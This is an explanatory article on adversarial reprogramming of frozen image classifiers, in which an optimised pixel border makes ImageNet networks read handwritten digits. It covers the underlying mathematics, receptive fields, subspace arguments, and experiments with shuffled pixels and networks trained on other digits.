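# Why a fixed ImageNet classifier can be made to read handwritten digits

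## How is an ImageNet classifier made to read digits without being changed?

Reprogramming is a technique for making a trained neural network do a new task without changing its parameters. It changes only the input and the rule for interpreting the output. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) first demonstrated it in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*. They took six publicly available networks that classify photographs by the object in them, and gave each one small images of handwritten digits surrounded by a wide border of coloured pixels. For each network, they used the same border around every digit, having optimised it beforehand on labelled examples. Each network classified between 95.0 and 97.5% of the digits correctly.

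They used the word "adversarial" because their motive was security. An attacker might use such a border to make somebody else's online photo service solve captchas. Later work often drops the word. *You Only Reprogram Once* (Li, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) calls the method visual reprogramming and describes it as two light attachments to a frozen network: a "visual prompt", which turns an image from the new task into an input the network accepts, and a "label mapping", which turns the network's output into an answer. The border of pixels is the visual prompt, which was earlier called the program. The source task, which the network learned, is naming objects in photographs, and the target task is reading digits.

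### What the classifier computes

ImageNet is a very large collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the part that became the standard benchmark. Human annotators sorted its pictures, which came from Flickr and other search engines, into 1,000 categories. The 2012 edition has 1,431,167 annotated images. The categories include sea snakes, sandwiches, vases and leopards, but no numerals.

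An ImageNet classifier is a function with 1,000 outputs, one per category. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) introduced Inception V3, one of the six networks in the 2018 experiments. Inception V3 takes a grid of 299 by 299 pixels, each with three numbers, for red, green and blue, rescaled to between −1 and 1. The grid passes through 42 layers, each of which turns one block of numbers into another.

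Most of the arithmetic in a layer is weighted sums. A unit multiplies each input by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. In a convolutional layer, each sum covers only a small window of the image. The same set of weights, called a filter, slides across the whole image and gives one sum per position. The first layer of Inception V3 has 32 filters, each 3 pixels wide, 3 pixels high and 3 colours deep, which makes 27 weights per filter and 864 in all. *Deep Learning for Visual Recognition* (2016), a master's thesis that tabulates the network layer by layer, gives a total of 23,816,528 parameters for the whole network.

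The network then applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit) to the sum. The ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(a) = max(0, a). Without a step like this, the 42 layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum of the pixels, and reprogramming would be impossible.

By the end the image has shrunk to 2,048 numbers. The last layer forms 1,000 different weighted sums of them, one per category. Each sum is a logit, the raw score of its category, and the full list of 1,000 logits is the network's response to the image. A formula called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

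p(k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_1000))

Training needs a single number that measures how wrong the network is, usually the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct category. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 categories has p = 0.001 and a loss of 6.9; at p = 0.9 the loss is about 0.1. The gradient, computed with calculus, lists how steeply the loss rises or falls as each weight increases. Gradient descent moves all the weights a little way against the gradient, then repeats this with new batches of photographs many thousands of times.

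Gradient descent can adjust an image's pixels as well as a network's weights. Stanford University's *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*, a set of course notes, describes a network as "a single differentiable score function" from raw pixels to class scores. The loss therefore has a slope with respect to every pixel, just as it does for every weight. Reprogramming holds the weights fixed and runs gradient descent on the pixels.

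### The 2018 procedure

The digits come from MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 greyscale images, each 28 by 28 pixels. Of these images, 60,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing.

The first step, before any optimisation, is to choose which ImageNet label will stand for each digit. Elsayed and colleagues used the first ten labels on ImageNet's list, which run from tench (a freshwater fish) to ostrich. *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2021) lists the mapping explicitly, with 0 as tench, 1 as goldfish, and so on in order. The mapping is a convention, since a tench has nothing to do with a zero, and it stays fixed while optimisation changes the program.

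Next, the digit goes into the centre of an otherwise empty canvas of 299 by 299 pixels. "Empty" means filled with zeros, which on a scale from −1 to 1 is a middling grey. Call the canvas with the digit on it X. The program is

P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

Here W is an array of adjustable numbers, one for each colour at each pixel position. M is a mask of the same size that holds 0 wherever the digit sits and 1 everywhere else, and the sign ⊙ means multiplying the two arrays entry by entry. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1, so that however far the optimisation pushes W, the border stays within the range of pixel values on which the network trained. The image that enters the network is the sum

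X_adv = X + P

Since tanh(0) = 0, the program is blank where the digit is. The canvas is blank everywhere else, so adding the two puts the program in a frame around the digit. Elsayed and colleagues say that the mask is optional and that they used it only to make the program's action easier to see.

A digit occupies 784 of the image's 89,401 pixel positions, or 0.9%. The border fills the other 88,617. Each position has three colour values, so the border contains 265,851 trainable numbers, about 1% of the number of parameters in Inception V3. The optimisation can adjust only these border values.

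It adjusts them so as to minimise

−log p(h(y) | X_adv) + λ‖W‖²

where y is the true digit and h(y) is the ImageNet label that stands for it. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, with "tench" as the correct answer for a picture of a zero. Because the softmax covers all 1,000 labels, this term falls when the score for tench rises, and it also falls when the scores of the other 999 labels drop. The border therefore has two jobs. It has to sort the digits among ten labels, and it has to keep the 990 unused labels out of the running. The second term adds up the squares of all the entries of W and multiplies the total by a constant λ, which was 0.05 for MNIST. It makes large entries expensive, as a guard against a border that fits the training digits too closely.

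Elsayed and colleagues ran the descent with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that sets a separate step size for each adjustable number based on its gradients so far. They took 60,000 steps with 400 digits each, or about 400 passes through the MNIST training set. Zheng and colleagues used a simpler version that is easier to follow. They started with a grey border. For each batch of digits, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the border pixels for each digit, then averaged these gradients. They moved every border value by one fixed step in the direction that should lower the loss, according to the average gradient, and clipped any value that had left the permitted range. The averaging matters because all digits share one border, so a change that helps with the threes and does equal harm with the eights cancels out.

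After gradient descent, the border is a fixed picture. To classify a new digit, a user pastes it into the middle, runs the network once, and looks up which digit the highest-scoring ImageNet label stands for.

### How well it worked

Elsayed and colleagues tried three target tasks on Inception and ResNet networks, including one hybrid of the two, and trained a separate program for every pairing of network and task. Besides MNIST, they used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and a counting task they designed. Each counting image is 36 pixels square and shows one to ten small white squares placed at random on a grid of sixteen cells. The ImageNet label "tench" stood for one square, "goldfish" for two, and so on up to "ostrich" for ten.

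| Network | Counting | MNIST, training images | MNIST, test images | CIFAR-10, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93% | 97.81% | 97.53% | 69.11% |
| Inception V4 | 99.99% | 96.38% | 96.46% | 66.83% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.94% | 97.73% | 97.44% | 67.19% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63% | 94.78% | 95.34% | 62.10% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43% | 96.50% | 96.64% | 63.01% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66% | 95.06% | 94.96% | 58.58% |

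Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on each task. The program misclassifies 247 of the 10,000 test digits on Inception V3 and 504 on the worst of the six networks. Each result is a single figure with no spread over repeated runs, so a half-point difference in accuracy between two networks may be due to chance. The final version of the paper, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2019), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, has the same accuracies.

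The border has not simply memorised its training digits, even though it has 265,851 adjustable numbers and was optimised over hundreds of passes through the same images. Memorised answers would be useless on digits that played no part in the optimisation, yet test accuracy is within 0.6 of a percentage point of training accuracy on all six networks, and slightly higher on three. The border therefore works for handwritten digits in general, or at least for digits like those in MNIST.

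The counting result is weaker evidence on this point than its 99.99% accuracy suggests. One to ten squares on a grid of sixteen places allow only 58,650 different pictures, and the test drew 100,000, so it must have contained many repeats, very probably including pictures from training. Counting therefore shows that a border can make the network give the right answers, but the MNIST result is needed to show that this carries over to new images.

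A target task can be harder even when it looks more like the source task. CIFAR-10 consists of photographs, including animals and vehicles like those in ImageNet, yet the programs do much worse on it than on digits. The gap between training and test accuracy is also wider, at 4.0 points on Inception V3. Elsayed and colleagues compare the test scores to those of a fully connected network with no convolution. They could not tell whether a border is incapable of doing better or the optimisation failed to find a better one.

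What makes the MNIST figures puzzling is a combination of circumstances. The labels are arbitrary, so nothing in the network's training gave the tench score any reason to rise for zeros and fall for ones. The weights are fixed, so the sums that make up the tench score are still the ones that training on photographs produced. And the inputs are alien: no photograph in ImageNet looks like a tiny digit in a field of optimised colour. Remove one of these conditions and much of the surprise goes. If the weights could move, this would be ordinary training. If the output scores could be recombined at will, it would be enough for the network to respond differently to different digits in any way whatever. With all of them in force, the border has to bring about both the difference between the digits and its delivery to ten outputs that somebody picked off the top of a list. (The same procedure works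 about as well when the pixels of the digits are scrambled, and much less well on most networks that have had no training.)

### Fine-tuning, new last layers and adversarial examples

Trained networks are routinely reused for other tasks, and one usual method is fine-tuning. It replaces the last layer with one that fits the new labels, then continues gradient descent on some or all of the trained weights. For Inception V3, that can mean adjusting more than 20 million weights. The result is a different network, which may no longer classify photographs well. Zheng and colleagues count it as an advantage of reprogramming that the network keeps its original function, so it can alternate between classifying photographs and reading digits, depending on whether the border is present.

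A method that takes less computation leaves every layer but the last one frozen. ESIEE's teaching material *Transfer Learning* calls this feature extraction and describes the frozen part as "a reusable image-to-feature converter". It is easy to confuse with reprogramming because nearly all of the network stays unchanged in both. In Inception V3, a new last layer for ten digits would need 2,048 weights and one bias per digit, or 20,490 numbers in total. The program used in reprogramming has thirteen times as many. The methods also differ in where the adjustable numbers are. A new last layer comes after the features, so training can choose whichever combination of them separates a 3 from an 8. The program comes before the first layer, so its effect has to pass through all 42 layers, ending in a weighted sum whose weights were learned from pictures of other things, such as fish.

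The last related technique is the adversarial example, an image altered so that a classifier gets it wrong, such as by labelling a cat as a computer. The change is typically too small for a person to notice. Reprogramming also uses gradient descent on pixels, but its border is large and visible, and the same border works for different images. The usual defence against adversarial examples is to include them in the training set. Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed an Inception V3 trained this way and got practically the same accuracy on MNIST, 97.52% against 97.53% for the standard model. They suggest that a defence fitted to small changes in photographs may not work against large borders and images unlike those the classifier was trained on.

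A single adversarial pattern can work on many images. In 2017, Brown and colleagues designed a patch that makes classifiers output "toaster" wherever it appears in the picture. Such a patch is much simpler than a program because it only has to produce the same label whatever else the picture contains, which a strong enough push towards that label can achieve. A program is also the same for every image, but the classifier's output has to vary with the 784 pixels in the middle.

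## How can a border of pixels change what the network does with the digit inside it?

The border is the same for every digit, so it can help only by changing how the digit's own pixels affect the scores. Whether it can do that depends on how the network computes the scores from the pixels.

### Why reprogramming fails on a linear model

A linear model has no ReLU and computes each score as a single weighted sum of all the pixels. Elsayed and colleagues divide that sum into the digit's share and the border's:

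score = v_x·x + v_θ·θ

Here x is the list of the digit's pixel values, θ is the list of the border's, and v_x and v_θ are the weights on each. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Since the weights never change and every digit has the same border, v_θ·θ is a constant. Changing the border changes this constant but not v_x, which alone determines how the score depends on the digit.

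A linear model with ImageNet's labels would have 1,000 such scores, so the border's 265,851 adjustable values could only set 1,000 constants. This could help a little, because the model picks tench over goldfish when the difference between their weighted sums of the digit's pixels exceeds some threshold, and the border could move that threshold. If the frozen weights already separated the digits to some extent, well-placed thresholds would make use of that separation. But the border could not change the weights on the digit's pixels.

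An attack like the "toaster" patch would need only a large constant. Elsayed and colleagues argue that methods that treat a network as approximately linear are good enough to find adversarial examples, but a program has to exploit the network's nonlinear behaviour.

### What a ReLU adds

Two ReLUs are enough to show the difference. Take an "image" of two pixels, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and a program that adds t1 to the first pixel and t2 to the second. If the network simply sums the results, then y = x1 + x2 + t1 + t2, and no program can separate the image (1, 0) from the image (0, 1), since both give 1 + t1 + t2. Now apply a ReLU to each pixel before the sum:

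y = relu(x1 + t1) + relu(x2 + t2)

| Image (x1, x2) | y with t = (0, 0) | y with t = (0, −1) | y with t = (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With t = (0, −1), the input to the second ReLU is either −1 or 0, and its output is 0 in both cases. Only the first pixel affects the output, so y = x1. With t = (−1, 0), the first ReLU always outputs 0 instead, so y = x2. The network is the same in every column of the table, and the program determines which of its two fixed detectors can affect y.

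The effect can also be partial. At t1 = −0.4, the first ReLU outputs 0.6 when x1 is 1 and 0 when x1 is 0, so the first pixel has a weight of 0.6. Any t1 between −1 and 0 gives it a weight of 1 + t1. In a linear model, changing t1 could not change the pixel's weight.

However, the program can only turn down detectors the network already has. No choice of t1 and t2 makes y large when exactly one pixel is 1 and small otherwise, because y never falls when a pixel goes from 0 to 1. For reprogramming to work in a larger network, some of its detectors have to respond to something useful about digits and have a path to the right labels.

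The same reasoning extends to deep networks. Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, use the term "activation pattern" for the list of which units are on and which are off for a given input. While the pattern stays fixed, each ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, so the whole network reduces to a linear function. Its score for a label is then

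score = v_x(s)·x + c(s)

where s is the activation pattern and c(s) is a constant. This is the linear model's formula again, except that the weights on the digit now depend on s, and s depends on the border as well as the digit. A border that switches some of the ReLUs on or off can therefore change how much each pixel of the digit counts.

### The program as a set of biases

In the two-pixel network, the program added a constant to the input of each ReLU. In a real network, the constant in that position is the bias, and a program has the same effect as a change of biases in the first layer. Take a first-layer filter with weights w and bias b, at one position on the image. Its window covers a patch X of the canvas that holds the digit, and the matching patch P of the program. The filter computes

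w·(X + P) + b = w·X + (w·P + b)

Adding the program to the image is therefore the same as raising the bias by w·P. A convolutional filter ordinarily uses one bias at every position, but P varies from place to place, and so does w·P. As Elsayed and colleagues note, the program in effect gives the network new parameters. The first layer of Inception V3 applies 32 filters at 149 × 149 positions each, so instead of 32 biases it has 710,432. The program cannot set them all independently, since it has only 265,851 numbers to do it with. (Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, base a proof about random two-layer networks on this device, with a program that covers every pixel and puts a negative bias on unhelpful neurons.)

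In the two-pixel network, the program values overlapped the input pixels, but a border program P is zero everywhere inside the digit's square. When a window lies wholly inside the square, w·P is therefore zero, and the unit's output is the same as it would be with no program. At the first layer, the border can affect the processing of a stroke only in windows that straddle the square's edge.

Its other effects have to come in later layers. A unit in the second layer adds up the outputs of several first-layer units. Some of these have windows on the digit and others have windows on the border, and the ones on the border give the same output whatever the digit is. So the second-layer unit computes

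relu(digit part + B)

where B is a constant that depends on the border. This is the two-pixel example one layer up, with the digit part in place of x1 and B in place of t1. B can be negative even though the outputs of ReLUs never are, because the second layer's weights can be negative. A border can therefore switch off a detector of some feature of the digit, provided that the detector also takes input from the border.

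### Where the border and the digit meet

Each unit depends on a limited patch of the image, its receptive field. AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, is convenient for working out how large these patches are. It has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, whose units each take input from the entire layer below. Zheng and colleagues, who had no part in the original experiments, reprogrammed AlexNet with a frame around a 28-pixel digit in an image 224 pixels wide.

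AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time, so the fields of neighbouring units start 4 pixels apart. Each later layer widens the field by one less than its window width, multiplied by the spacing in image pixels of the units below it. A max-pooling layer follows the first convolution and keeps the largest value in each window of 3 by 3 units. It widens the field to 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels and moves two units at a time, which doubles the spacing to 8 pixels. The second convolution has a window of 5 by 5 units, so its field is 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 pixels wide.

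| Layer of AlexNet | Window | Step | Width of receptive field, in pixels | Largest share of the field a 28-pixel digit can fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 100% |
| Max pooling | 3 | 2 | 19 | 100% |
| Convolution 2 | 5 | 1 | 51 | 30% |
| Max pooling | 3 | 2 | 67 | 17% |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 1 | 99 | 8% |
| Convolution 4 | 3 | 1 | 131 | 5% |
| Convolution 5 | 3 | 1 | 163 | 3% |

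The first convolution uses 11-pixel windows, which fit easily inside the digit's square. Depending on how the grid of windows lines up with the digit, either 25 windows cover only the digit and 56 straddle its edge, or 16 cover only the digit and 84 straddle its edge. The border directly affects the units whose windows straddle the edge. When max pooling combines these units with units that cover only the digit, a strong response to the border can also displace a weaker response to the digit.

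From the second convolution on, each unit's receptive field is wider than the digit, so the border can affect every unit that the digit can affect. By the fifth convolution, a single receptive field can include both a corner of the image and the whole digit.

In Inception V3 this takes more layers, since its early filters are only 3 pixels wide. In the released version of the network, the receptive field is 23 pixels wide after five convolutions and one pooling step, and 31 pixels wide after the next pooling step. Most of the network's 42 layers come after that.

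These widths are upper limits. They show which pixels can affect a unit, but not how strongly. The network combines the digit with the pixels closest to it in the earliest layers, which fits Elsayed and colleagues' finding that a much smaller border still works, though less accurately.

The two also have to meet at the right kind of operation. Near its end, Inception V3 has a grid of 8 by 8 positions with 2,048 numbers at each. It averages them over the 64 positions, and the last layer forms weighted sums of the averages. Suppose that some positions depended only on the digit and all the others only on the border. If D is the sum over the digit's positions and B the sum over the border's, a label with weights w would get the score

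w·D/64 + w·B/64

plus its bias. The second term is the same for every digit, so this is the linear model over again. Averaging puts the two in the same sum, but it doesn't let either one change the effect of the other. The softmax doesn't help, because it never changes which label has the highest score. In Inception V3 the border therefore has to do its work before the averaging, at ReLUs or pooling steps that take input from both. AlexNet has further opportunities near the end, since ReLUs follow its first two fully connected layers.

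Nonlinear layers do not guarantee that reprogramming will work. Zheng and colleagues also tried to reprogram a small convolutional network, trained on handwritten Chinese digits, to read MNIST digits, but failed despite trying to tune the optimisation.

No published study appears to trace how the border and digit interact layer by layer. Such a study could compare which ReLUs are on with a learned border and with a plain grey one. It could also replace the learned border's contribution at a single layer with the grey border's, to find where the network stops reading digits. Switching detectors on and off could explain reprogramming, and the receptive fields show where this could happen, but without such measurements it is unknown how much this mechanism contributes in a trained network.

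### Does a deep network have enough activation patterns?

Elsayed and colleagues mention two earlier results, one theoretical and one experimental, that might make their success less surprising. They claim only that reprogramming is "consistent with" these results, which leaves open how much support the results give.

As Elsayed and colleagues summarise it, the theoretical result from Raghu and colleagues is that the number of different output patterns along a one-dimensional path through the space of inputs can grow exponentially with the network's depth. Gradually fading the border in from plain grey to its final colours is one such path. Each new activation pattern can apply new weights to the digit. With so many patterns available, perhaps one of them lets the network read digits.

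Raghu and colleagues prove something narrower than this. They show that a fully connected network with m inputs and n hidden layers of k ReLUs each has at most on the order of k^(mn) activation patterns, whatever its weights are. A particular network may have far fewer, and if all its weights are zero, it has only one. They also show that when a curve passes through a fully connected network with random weights, its average length grows exponentially with depth if the weights are large enough and the curve is not a straight line. A further theorem relates length to the number of times that units switch, but it covers networks with "hard tanh" units instead of ReLUs. A hard-tanh unit's output rises in a straight line from −1 to 1 and is flat on either side, and the theorem assumes that the units are always on the flat parts except when they switch.

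In their experiments, which go beyond the theorems, curves also grew longer in a convolutional ReLU network for CIFAR-10, and training made them longer still. But pooling layers and batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs, shortened them. The Inception and ResNet networks that Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed use both.

Typical weights also do not produce exponential growth. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) count the regions of input space within which a network computes a single linear function. They prove that with random weights of a reasonable size, the average number of regions along a line or curve is proportional to the number of neurons, regardless of depth. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, they found about one region per neuron along a line at the start, and the number stayed close to that through training.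 Exponentially many regions are possible only with special weights. One known construction uses 3n + 4 neurons to produce a sawtooth with 2^n teeth, but a little random noise in its weights and biases removes most of the teeth. A companion paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019), covers the case where many input dimensions vary at once. It proves that the average number of activation patterns at initialisation is at most the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of input dimensions, at any depth.

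This undercuts the appeal to depth, but a border still has an enormous number of patterns available, because the count is a number raised to the power of 265,851. The argument's main weakness is that counting activation patterns doesn't show which functions they compute. The two-pixel network has several patterns, and none of them picks out the images with exactly one pixel on. Likewise, a huge collection of linear functions may not include one that maps zeros to tench and ones to goldfish.

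Two other experiments by Raghu and colleagues are closer to the case of a program. In the first, they trained a single layer of a fully connected network with random weights on MNIST and kept the other layers frozen. The closer the trained layer was to the input, the better the result. In the second, they added noise to one layer at a time in a trained CIFAR-10 network. Noise in the first layer cut accuracy by 0.7 (on a scale from 0 to 1), while noise of the same size in the fifth layer cut it by barely 0.02. So changes near the input, where a program acts, can strongly affect what a network computes. But the noise experiment only shows that such changes can do damage, and the training experiment changed the layer's weights, which a program can't do directly.

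### Is a small subspace enough?

The 2019 version of Elsayed and colleagues' paper adds a second argument. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, showed that networks can often learn a task even when training can move their parameters in only a few directions. For a network with D parameters, they set

w = w₀ + Az

where w is the list of all the parameters, w₀ is a random starting point, and A is a fixed random array with D rows and d columns. Training adjusts only z, a list of d numbers. Li and colleagues increased d until the network reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training, and took that value of d as a measure of the problem's intrinsic dimension.

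For MNIST, a fully connected network with 199,210 parameters needed only about 750 dimensions, and LeNet, a small convolutional network with 44,426 parameters, needed 290. When Li and colleagues scrambled the pixels of all the images in the same way, LeNet needed 1,400, while the fully connected network still needed about 750 because pixel order makes no difference to it.

A program is equivalent to a change in first-layer biases, so it also moves a network's parameters within a subspace, if the biases at different positions are counted as separate parameters. The border has 265,851 dimensions, over 350 times as many as the fully connected network needed. But the direction of a subspace matters as well as its size, so this comparison makes successful reprogramming look more certain than it is.

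Each of Li and colleagues' random directions changes parameters throughout the network, while a program's directions all lie among the first-layer biases. A program's subspace is therefore aligned with some of the parameter axes. Li and colleagues chose random orientations partly to avoid this kind of alignment, since it could make a subspace either more or less likely to contain a solution.

*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines the intrinsic dimension of a set of solutions as the smallest d for which a random plane of dimension d meets the set with probability one. A particular plane of dimension d or higher can still miss the set. Suppose the solutions form an infinite horizontal sheet one metre above an infinite floor. A straight line in a random direction will cross the sheet, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. The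 floor has two dimensions but never meets the sheet, because the two are parallel.

Araya and colleagues give the example of finding a list of numbers that add up to 1. Almost any fixed list can be scaled to do this, but (1, −1, 0, …, 0) cannot, because its sum is zero whatever the factor. The linear model at the start of this section is a similar exception. Adjusting the border values, however many there are, changes only the model's constants, so it can't perform a task that requires different weights on the digit. A nonlinear network avoids this particular limitation because the border and digit interact, but Li and colleagues' dimension count doesn't measure that interaction.

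Li and colleagues began with random weights, and their subspaces included the last layer, so the network could learn its output labels along with everything else. A program starts from trained weights and cannot change the last layer. Its values must also stay between −1 and 1, whereas z has no such limits.

Gradient descent may not find a solution even in a subspace that contains one. Araya and colleagues treat an intersection with the set of solutions as a requirement for successful training, which is weaker than a guarantee. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even for random subspaces, researchers typically find the necessary dimension by experiment rather than predict it from the shape of the loss. The evidence for the subspace that a border can reach also comes from experiment.

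## Does it depend on any likeness between digits and photographs?

A border can only use detectors that the frozen network already has, so a network trained on photographs must contain some that respond differently to different digits. Detectors of edges and strokes are the obvious candidates. A photograph of an ostrich has edges along its neck and legs, and a handwritten 1 is little more than two parallel edges. If the early layers of an ImageNet classifier detect edges at various angles, they already extract some of the information needed to tell digits apart, and the border only has to make the network match those responses to the right labels.

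Elsayed and colleagues took this explanation from research on transfer learning, which reuses what a network learned on one task for another. They point out that networks trained on images develop filters in their early layers that resemble Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small patch of parallel light and dark stripes that responds most strongly to a line or edge at one angle. Such filters appear with different training images and different training goals, including some that use no labels. Other researchers had found that a linear classifier trained on the outputs of a frozen convolutional network could do tasks the network was not trained for.

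If a likeness between digits and photographs explains reprogramming, accuracy should fall when the target images have no strokes and rise when the source images look more like digits than photographs do. Researchers have tested both predictions.

### Scrambled pixels

Elsayed and colleagues rearranged the pixels of every MNIST image according to one fixed random permutation, which removed the strokes and made each digit look like random speckle. They then optimised new borders for the same six networks, with the same settings as for ordinary digits. In the 2019 version of the paper, they did the same with CIFAR-10. The table gives the test accuracies and, in brackets, the change in percentage points from the accuracy on unscrambled images.

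| Network | Shuffled MNIST | Shuffled CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.09% (−0.44) | 55.78% (−13.33) |
| Inception V4 | 97.15% (+0.69) | 56.18% (−10.65) |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 96.83% (−0.61) | 55.07% (−12.12) |
| ResNet V2 152 | 96.91% (+1.57) | 56.24% (−5.86) |
| ResNet V2 101 | 96.78% (+0.14) | 56.12% (−6.89) |
| ResNet V2 50 | 97.17% (+2.21) | 56.14% (−2.44) |

Scrambling the digits did not lower accuracy overall, and four of the six networks did slightly better on scrambled digits than on ordinary ones. Scrambling CIFAR-10 lowered every network's accuracy and narrowed the gap between the best and worst networks from 10.5 points to 1.2. Whatever made Inception V3 better than ResNet V2 50 at classifying small photographs did not help once the pixels were scrambled.

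The two results explain a small change in the paper's wording. The 2018 version has only the scrambled digits, and in it Elsayed and colleagues concluded that transferring knowledge between the original and new data "does not explain" reprogramming, although their introduction had the milder "do not fully explain". In the 2019 version, they concluded from both results that such transfer "does not completely explain" it. They give no reason for the change, but the CIFAR-10 result justifies it. The network lost 13 points when the target images stopped looking like images, so some of its accuracy had depended on that resemblance.

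Elsayed and colleagues attribute the drop to the network's convolutional structure, which doesn't help with scrambled images. But that structure (small windows and shared filters) is part of the network's design and exists without any training. Scrambling also undermines the filters learned from photographs, so it is hard to say how much each contributes to the drop. The two sets of CIFAR-10 programs were also optimised differently. For the scrambled images, Elsayed and colleagues tuned the settings for each network on held-out data, while for ordinary CIFAR-10 they list nearly identical settings for all six. If the tuning helped, the true drop from scrambling is larger than the table suggests.

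"Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks" describes the 55 to 56% accuracy on shuffled CIFAR-10 images as comparable to that of a fully connected network, for which pixel order makes no difference. It makes the same comparison, citing a different paper, for the ordinary CIFAR-10 programs, which scored 59 to 69%. The comparison is therefore too loose to show that the reprogrammed networks had lost every advantage of convolution.

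### What a fixed permutation leaves intact

A fixed permutation destroys everything that depends on which pixels are neighbours. Strokes break up into separate dots, so the curves, loops and corners that a person uses to read a digit disappear. But the images lose no information, since anyone who knows the permutation can undo it. Each pixel keeps its brightness and moves to the same new place in every image. A pixel that is usually bright in ones and dark in zeros will still be so at its new position.

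For some classifiers this means that scrambling changes nothing. Write Πx for the scrambled version of a digit x, and w for the weights of a linear classifier. Then

(Πw)·(Πx) = w·x

so scrambling the weights in the same way gives exactly the same scores. Distances between images stay the same too, because ‖Πx − Πx′‖ = ‖x − x′‖. A classifier that gives each digit the label of the most similar training image will therefore make the same mistakes as before. A different random permutation for each image would do far more damage, since it would preserve only the number of pixels of each brightness.

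Scrambling the pixels does affect a convolutional network, because its early filters combine only neighbouring pixels. A 3-by-3 filter that used to cover a piece of a stroke now covers nine pixels from scattered parts of the digit. When Li and colleagues trained LeNet from random weights, it needed almost five times as many dimensions for scrambled digits as for ordinary ones.

An edge filter can still be useful on shuffled digits. For example, the permutation might put a pixel from the middle of the digit next to one from a corner. The corner is nearly always black, while the middle is usually white in a 1 and black in a 0. A filter that responds to contrast between the two pixels will then respond to ones and not to zeros, even though there is no stroke to detect. Shuffled MNIST therefore shows that reprogramming does not need the shapes of the digits, but the filters learned from photographs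 may still contribute, because they respond to contrast and the shuffled images are full of it.

The different outcomes for MNIST and CIFAR-10 fit this account. Classifiers that ignore pixel order do well on MNIST, so losing the shapes does little harm. In CIFAR-10, a cat can be anywhere in the picture and any colour, so the brightness of a particular pixel is much less useful for identifying the class, and local patterns matter more.

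### Networks trained on other digits

Zheng and colleagues tested whether likeness matters by changing the source task instead. They were surprised that they could not reprogram the small network trained on Chinese digits, since MNIST also consists of digits. This led them to run a larger comparison of fourteen combinations of network, source task and target task.

Zheng and colleagues used AlexNet, EfficientNet (a more recent ImageNet classifier) and CWNet, a small network with four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 200 units before its output. The Chinese digits came from HCL2000, a database of handwritten characters, which provided 7,000 training images and 3,000 test images in ten classes. In six combinations, they reprogrammed AlexNet and EfficientNet from ImageNet to MNIST, Chinese digits and CIFAR-10. In four more, they reprogrammed AlexNet and CWNet between MNIST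 and the Chinese digits, in both directions. The last four used AlexNet and EfficientNet with random weights.

They optimised each program on 5,000 images from the target task's training set, for 100 passes in batches of 50, and tested it on 1,000 images. They mapped the labels in order, as in the 2018 experiments, but removed the ImageNet networks' other 990 outputs, so the border did not have to keep those scores down. The table below gives accuracy on the two digit tasks before and after adding the program.

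| Source task | Network | MNIST, before | MNIST, after | Chinese digits, before | Chinese digits, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | EfficientNet | 14.3% | 90.6% | 5.3% | 98.1% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 11.6% | 90.1% | 2.5% | 97.2% |
| MNIST | AlexNet | – | – | 12.8% | 49.1% |
| MNIST | CWNet | – | – | 9.5% | 45.3% |
| Chinese digits | AlexNet | 9.9% | 21.8% | – | – |
| Chinese digits | CWNet | 9.9% | 19.1% | – | – |
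| None (random weights) | AlexNet | 11.8% | 20.5% | 9.0% | 28.7% |
| None (random weights) | EfficientNet | 11.8% | 11.8% | 9.0% | 9.0% |

Networks trained on photographs read both MNIST and Chinese digits well, but networks trained on one kind of digit read the other badly. The network's design cannot explain this difference, because AlexNet was tested with four different sets of weights. It reads 90.1% of MNIST digits after training on photographs, but only 21.8% after training on Chinese digits. With random weights it reads just 13 fewer per 1,000, a difference that chance could easily produce.

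Likeness also cannot explain why the direction matters, since it is the same both ways. AlexNet gets 49.1% when it is trained on MNIST and made to read Chinese digits, but 21.8% in the reverse direction. Part of the gap may come from the target task, because the ImageNet networks also did better on Chinese digits than on MNIST. Part may come from the source task, because MNIST has more than eight times as many training images as the Chinese set.

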